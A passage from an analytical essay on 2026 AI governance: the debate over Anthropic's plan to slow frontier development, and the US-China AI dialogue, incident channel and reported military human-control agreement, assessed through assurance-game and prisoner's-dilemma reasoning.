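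*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Their replies fit an assurance game among American companies, in which each would slow down if the others did. But a favorable reply doesn't commit a company to anything, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its competitors to slow down. The outside evaluators are better evidence, because they could report a company that broke its word. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A leader usually gains the most from an agreement that slows everyone.

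The opposition came mostly from people who thought America had to win. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who posted that week that whoever won AI would win. If the president believes this, he sees the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which evidence of Chinese restraint would not persuade him to slow down.

The administration's policy did not always match its slogans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that a White House accord had recommended steps similar to Anthropic's evaluators for the whole industry. He also called for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and he wanted talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims may conflict, because the controls that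 protect the lead also give Beijing a reason to doubt American intentions.

The debate gives some support to the domestic explanation, because most of the plan could go ahead without China. But fear of falling behind China limited how much American companies were supposed to slow down.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to a statement from China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Both put this in writing, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical texts. The American government promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government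 promised it "in November 2026".

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout the passage. More seriously, the White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Without a definition, either side could decide that an embarrassing accident did not count.

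The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 produced less in writing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to require human involvement before any major military operation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese government's published account, does not mention this agreement. It says Xi called on the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, which is a broader and vaguer aim. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, which the Chinese account does not mention either.

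| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | In writing | In writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | In writing | In writing |
| Using the term "super intelligence" | In writing | Text uses "AI" |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent's interview | Absent from Xinhua's account |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Press report | Absent from Xinhua's account |
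| AI always under human control | – | In writing, as Xi's call to both countries |

The two commitments that appear in both sides' documents concern communication. Neither limits anyone's AI effort, so they would do little in a prisoner's dilemma. They could be useful in an assurance game, because a government that reports its own accidents gives the other side some reason to trust it. Accident reports also reveal less about capability than a full inspection would, although a detailed one might still show what a model can do.

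The reported military agreement would be harder to rely on even if both sides wrote it down. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's version covers only "major" operations, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or a program made a decision inside a command center. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The country that feels most threatened could therefore have the most reason to break the agreement.

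The two governments also disagree about who else should take part. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance, while China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules on AI. This disagreement matters most if a common cause is driving AI development everywhere, because a two-country agreement would then leave out more and more of it.

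Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. He may be right that the two governments can keep safety and rivalry apart, since they could both lose from an accident. But a government judging the other's intentions will look at the chip rules as well as the promises. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could define what counts as an incident and put the military commitment in writing.
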